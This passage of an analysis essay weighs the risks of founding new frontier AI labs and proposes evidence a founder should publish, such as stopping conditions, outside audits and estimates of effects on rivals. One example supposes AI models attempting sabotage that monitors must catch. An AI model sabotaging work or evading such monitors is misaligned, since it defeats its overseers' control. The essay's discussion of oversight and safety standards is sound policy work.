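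Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than the evidence allows. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and many researchers who take the danger seriously think disaster is much less likely. Their ban would also need governments that now fear each other to inspect each other's datacentres. Bessent's remarks show that such inspections are a long way off.

But a weaker form of their criticism weakens the argument nearly as much. Suppose the risk is 20%, and nobody knows how to reduce 16 points of it. A lab that halves the rest still runs an 18% risk, so even a little extra haste among its rivals would cancel its advantage. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Pachocki says no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. These admissions suggest that careful people may know how to remove only a small part of the risk.

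### What a new founder should have to show

Coxon would require anyone hurrying towards superintelligence to have "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Few founders could honestly claim that much. A more practical standard would require four kinds of evidence before the lab raises any money.

The founder should publish conditions for stopping that are precise enough for an outsider to tell when the lab has met them. For example, a lab could promise to stop training larger models if its monitors catch fewer than 95% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. The founder should also publish a condition for closing the lab altogether. A founder who starts a lab because a particular rival is reckless should say what that rival could do to make the new lab unnecessary.

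Somebody outside the lab must be able to enforce these conditions. Pachocki wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards across the industry. But New York legislator Alex Bores points out in Axios that OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A new founder could do better by publicly supporting such laws and, until they pass, signing a contract that lets a supplier of computing power cut the lab off if an independent auditor finds a breach.

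The founder also needs a specific reason why the last failure won't happen again. A good test is whether the new safeguard would have changed what happened at the old lab. Giving the board more legal power, for example, wouldn't have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, because they already had the legal power they needed. Claiming better values is an even weaker answer, because the previous lab's founders claimed them too.

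Finally, the founder should estimate the lab's effect on its rivals. The estimate should cover who would otherwise get the staff and money, how much sooner rivals are likely to release their next models, and how much more careful they might become. It will be rough, but publishing it lets others check it two years later. No founder of a major lab is known to have published one.

These demands would not stop a careless founder from starting a lab, and they might discourage a careful one. But a new frontier lab needs investors and experienced researchers before it can train anything, and those who care about safety can refuse to take part until they have seen the evidence.
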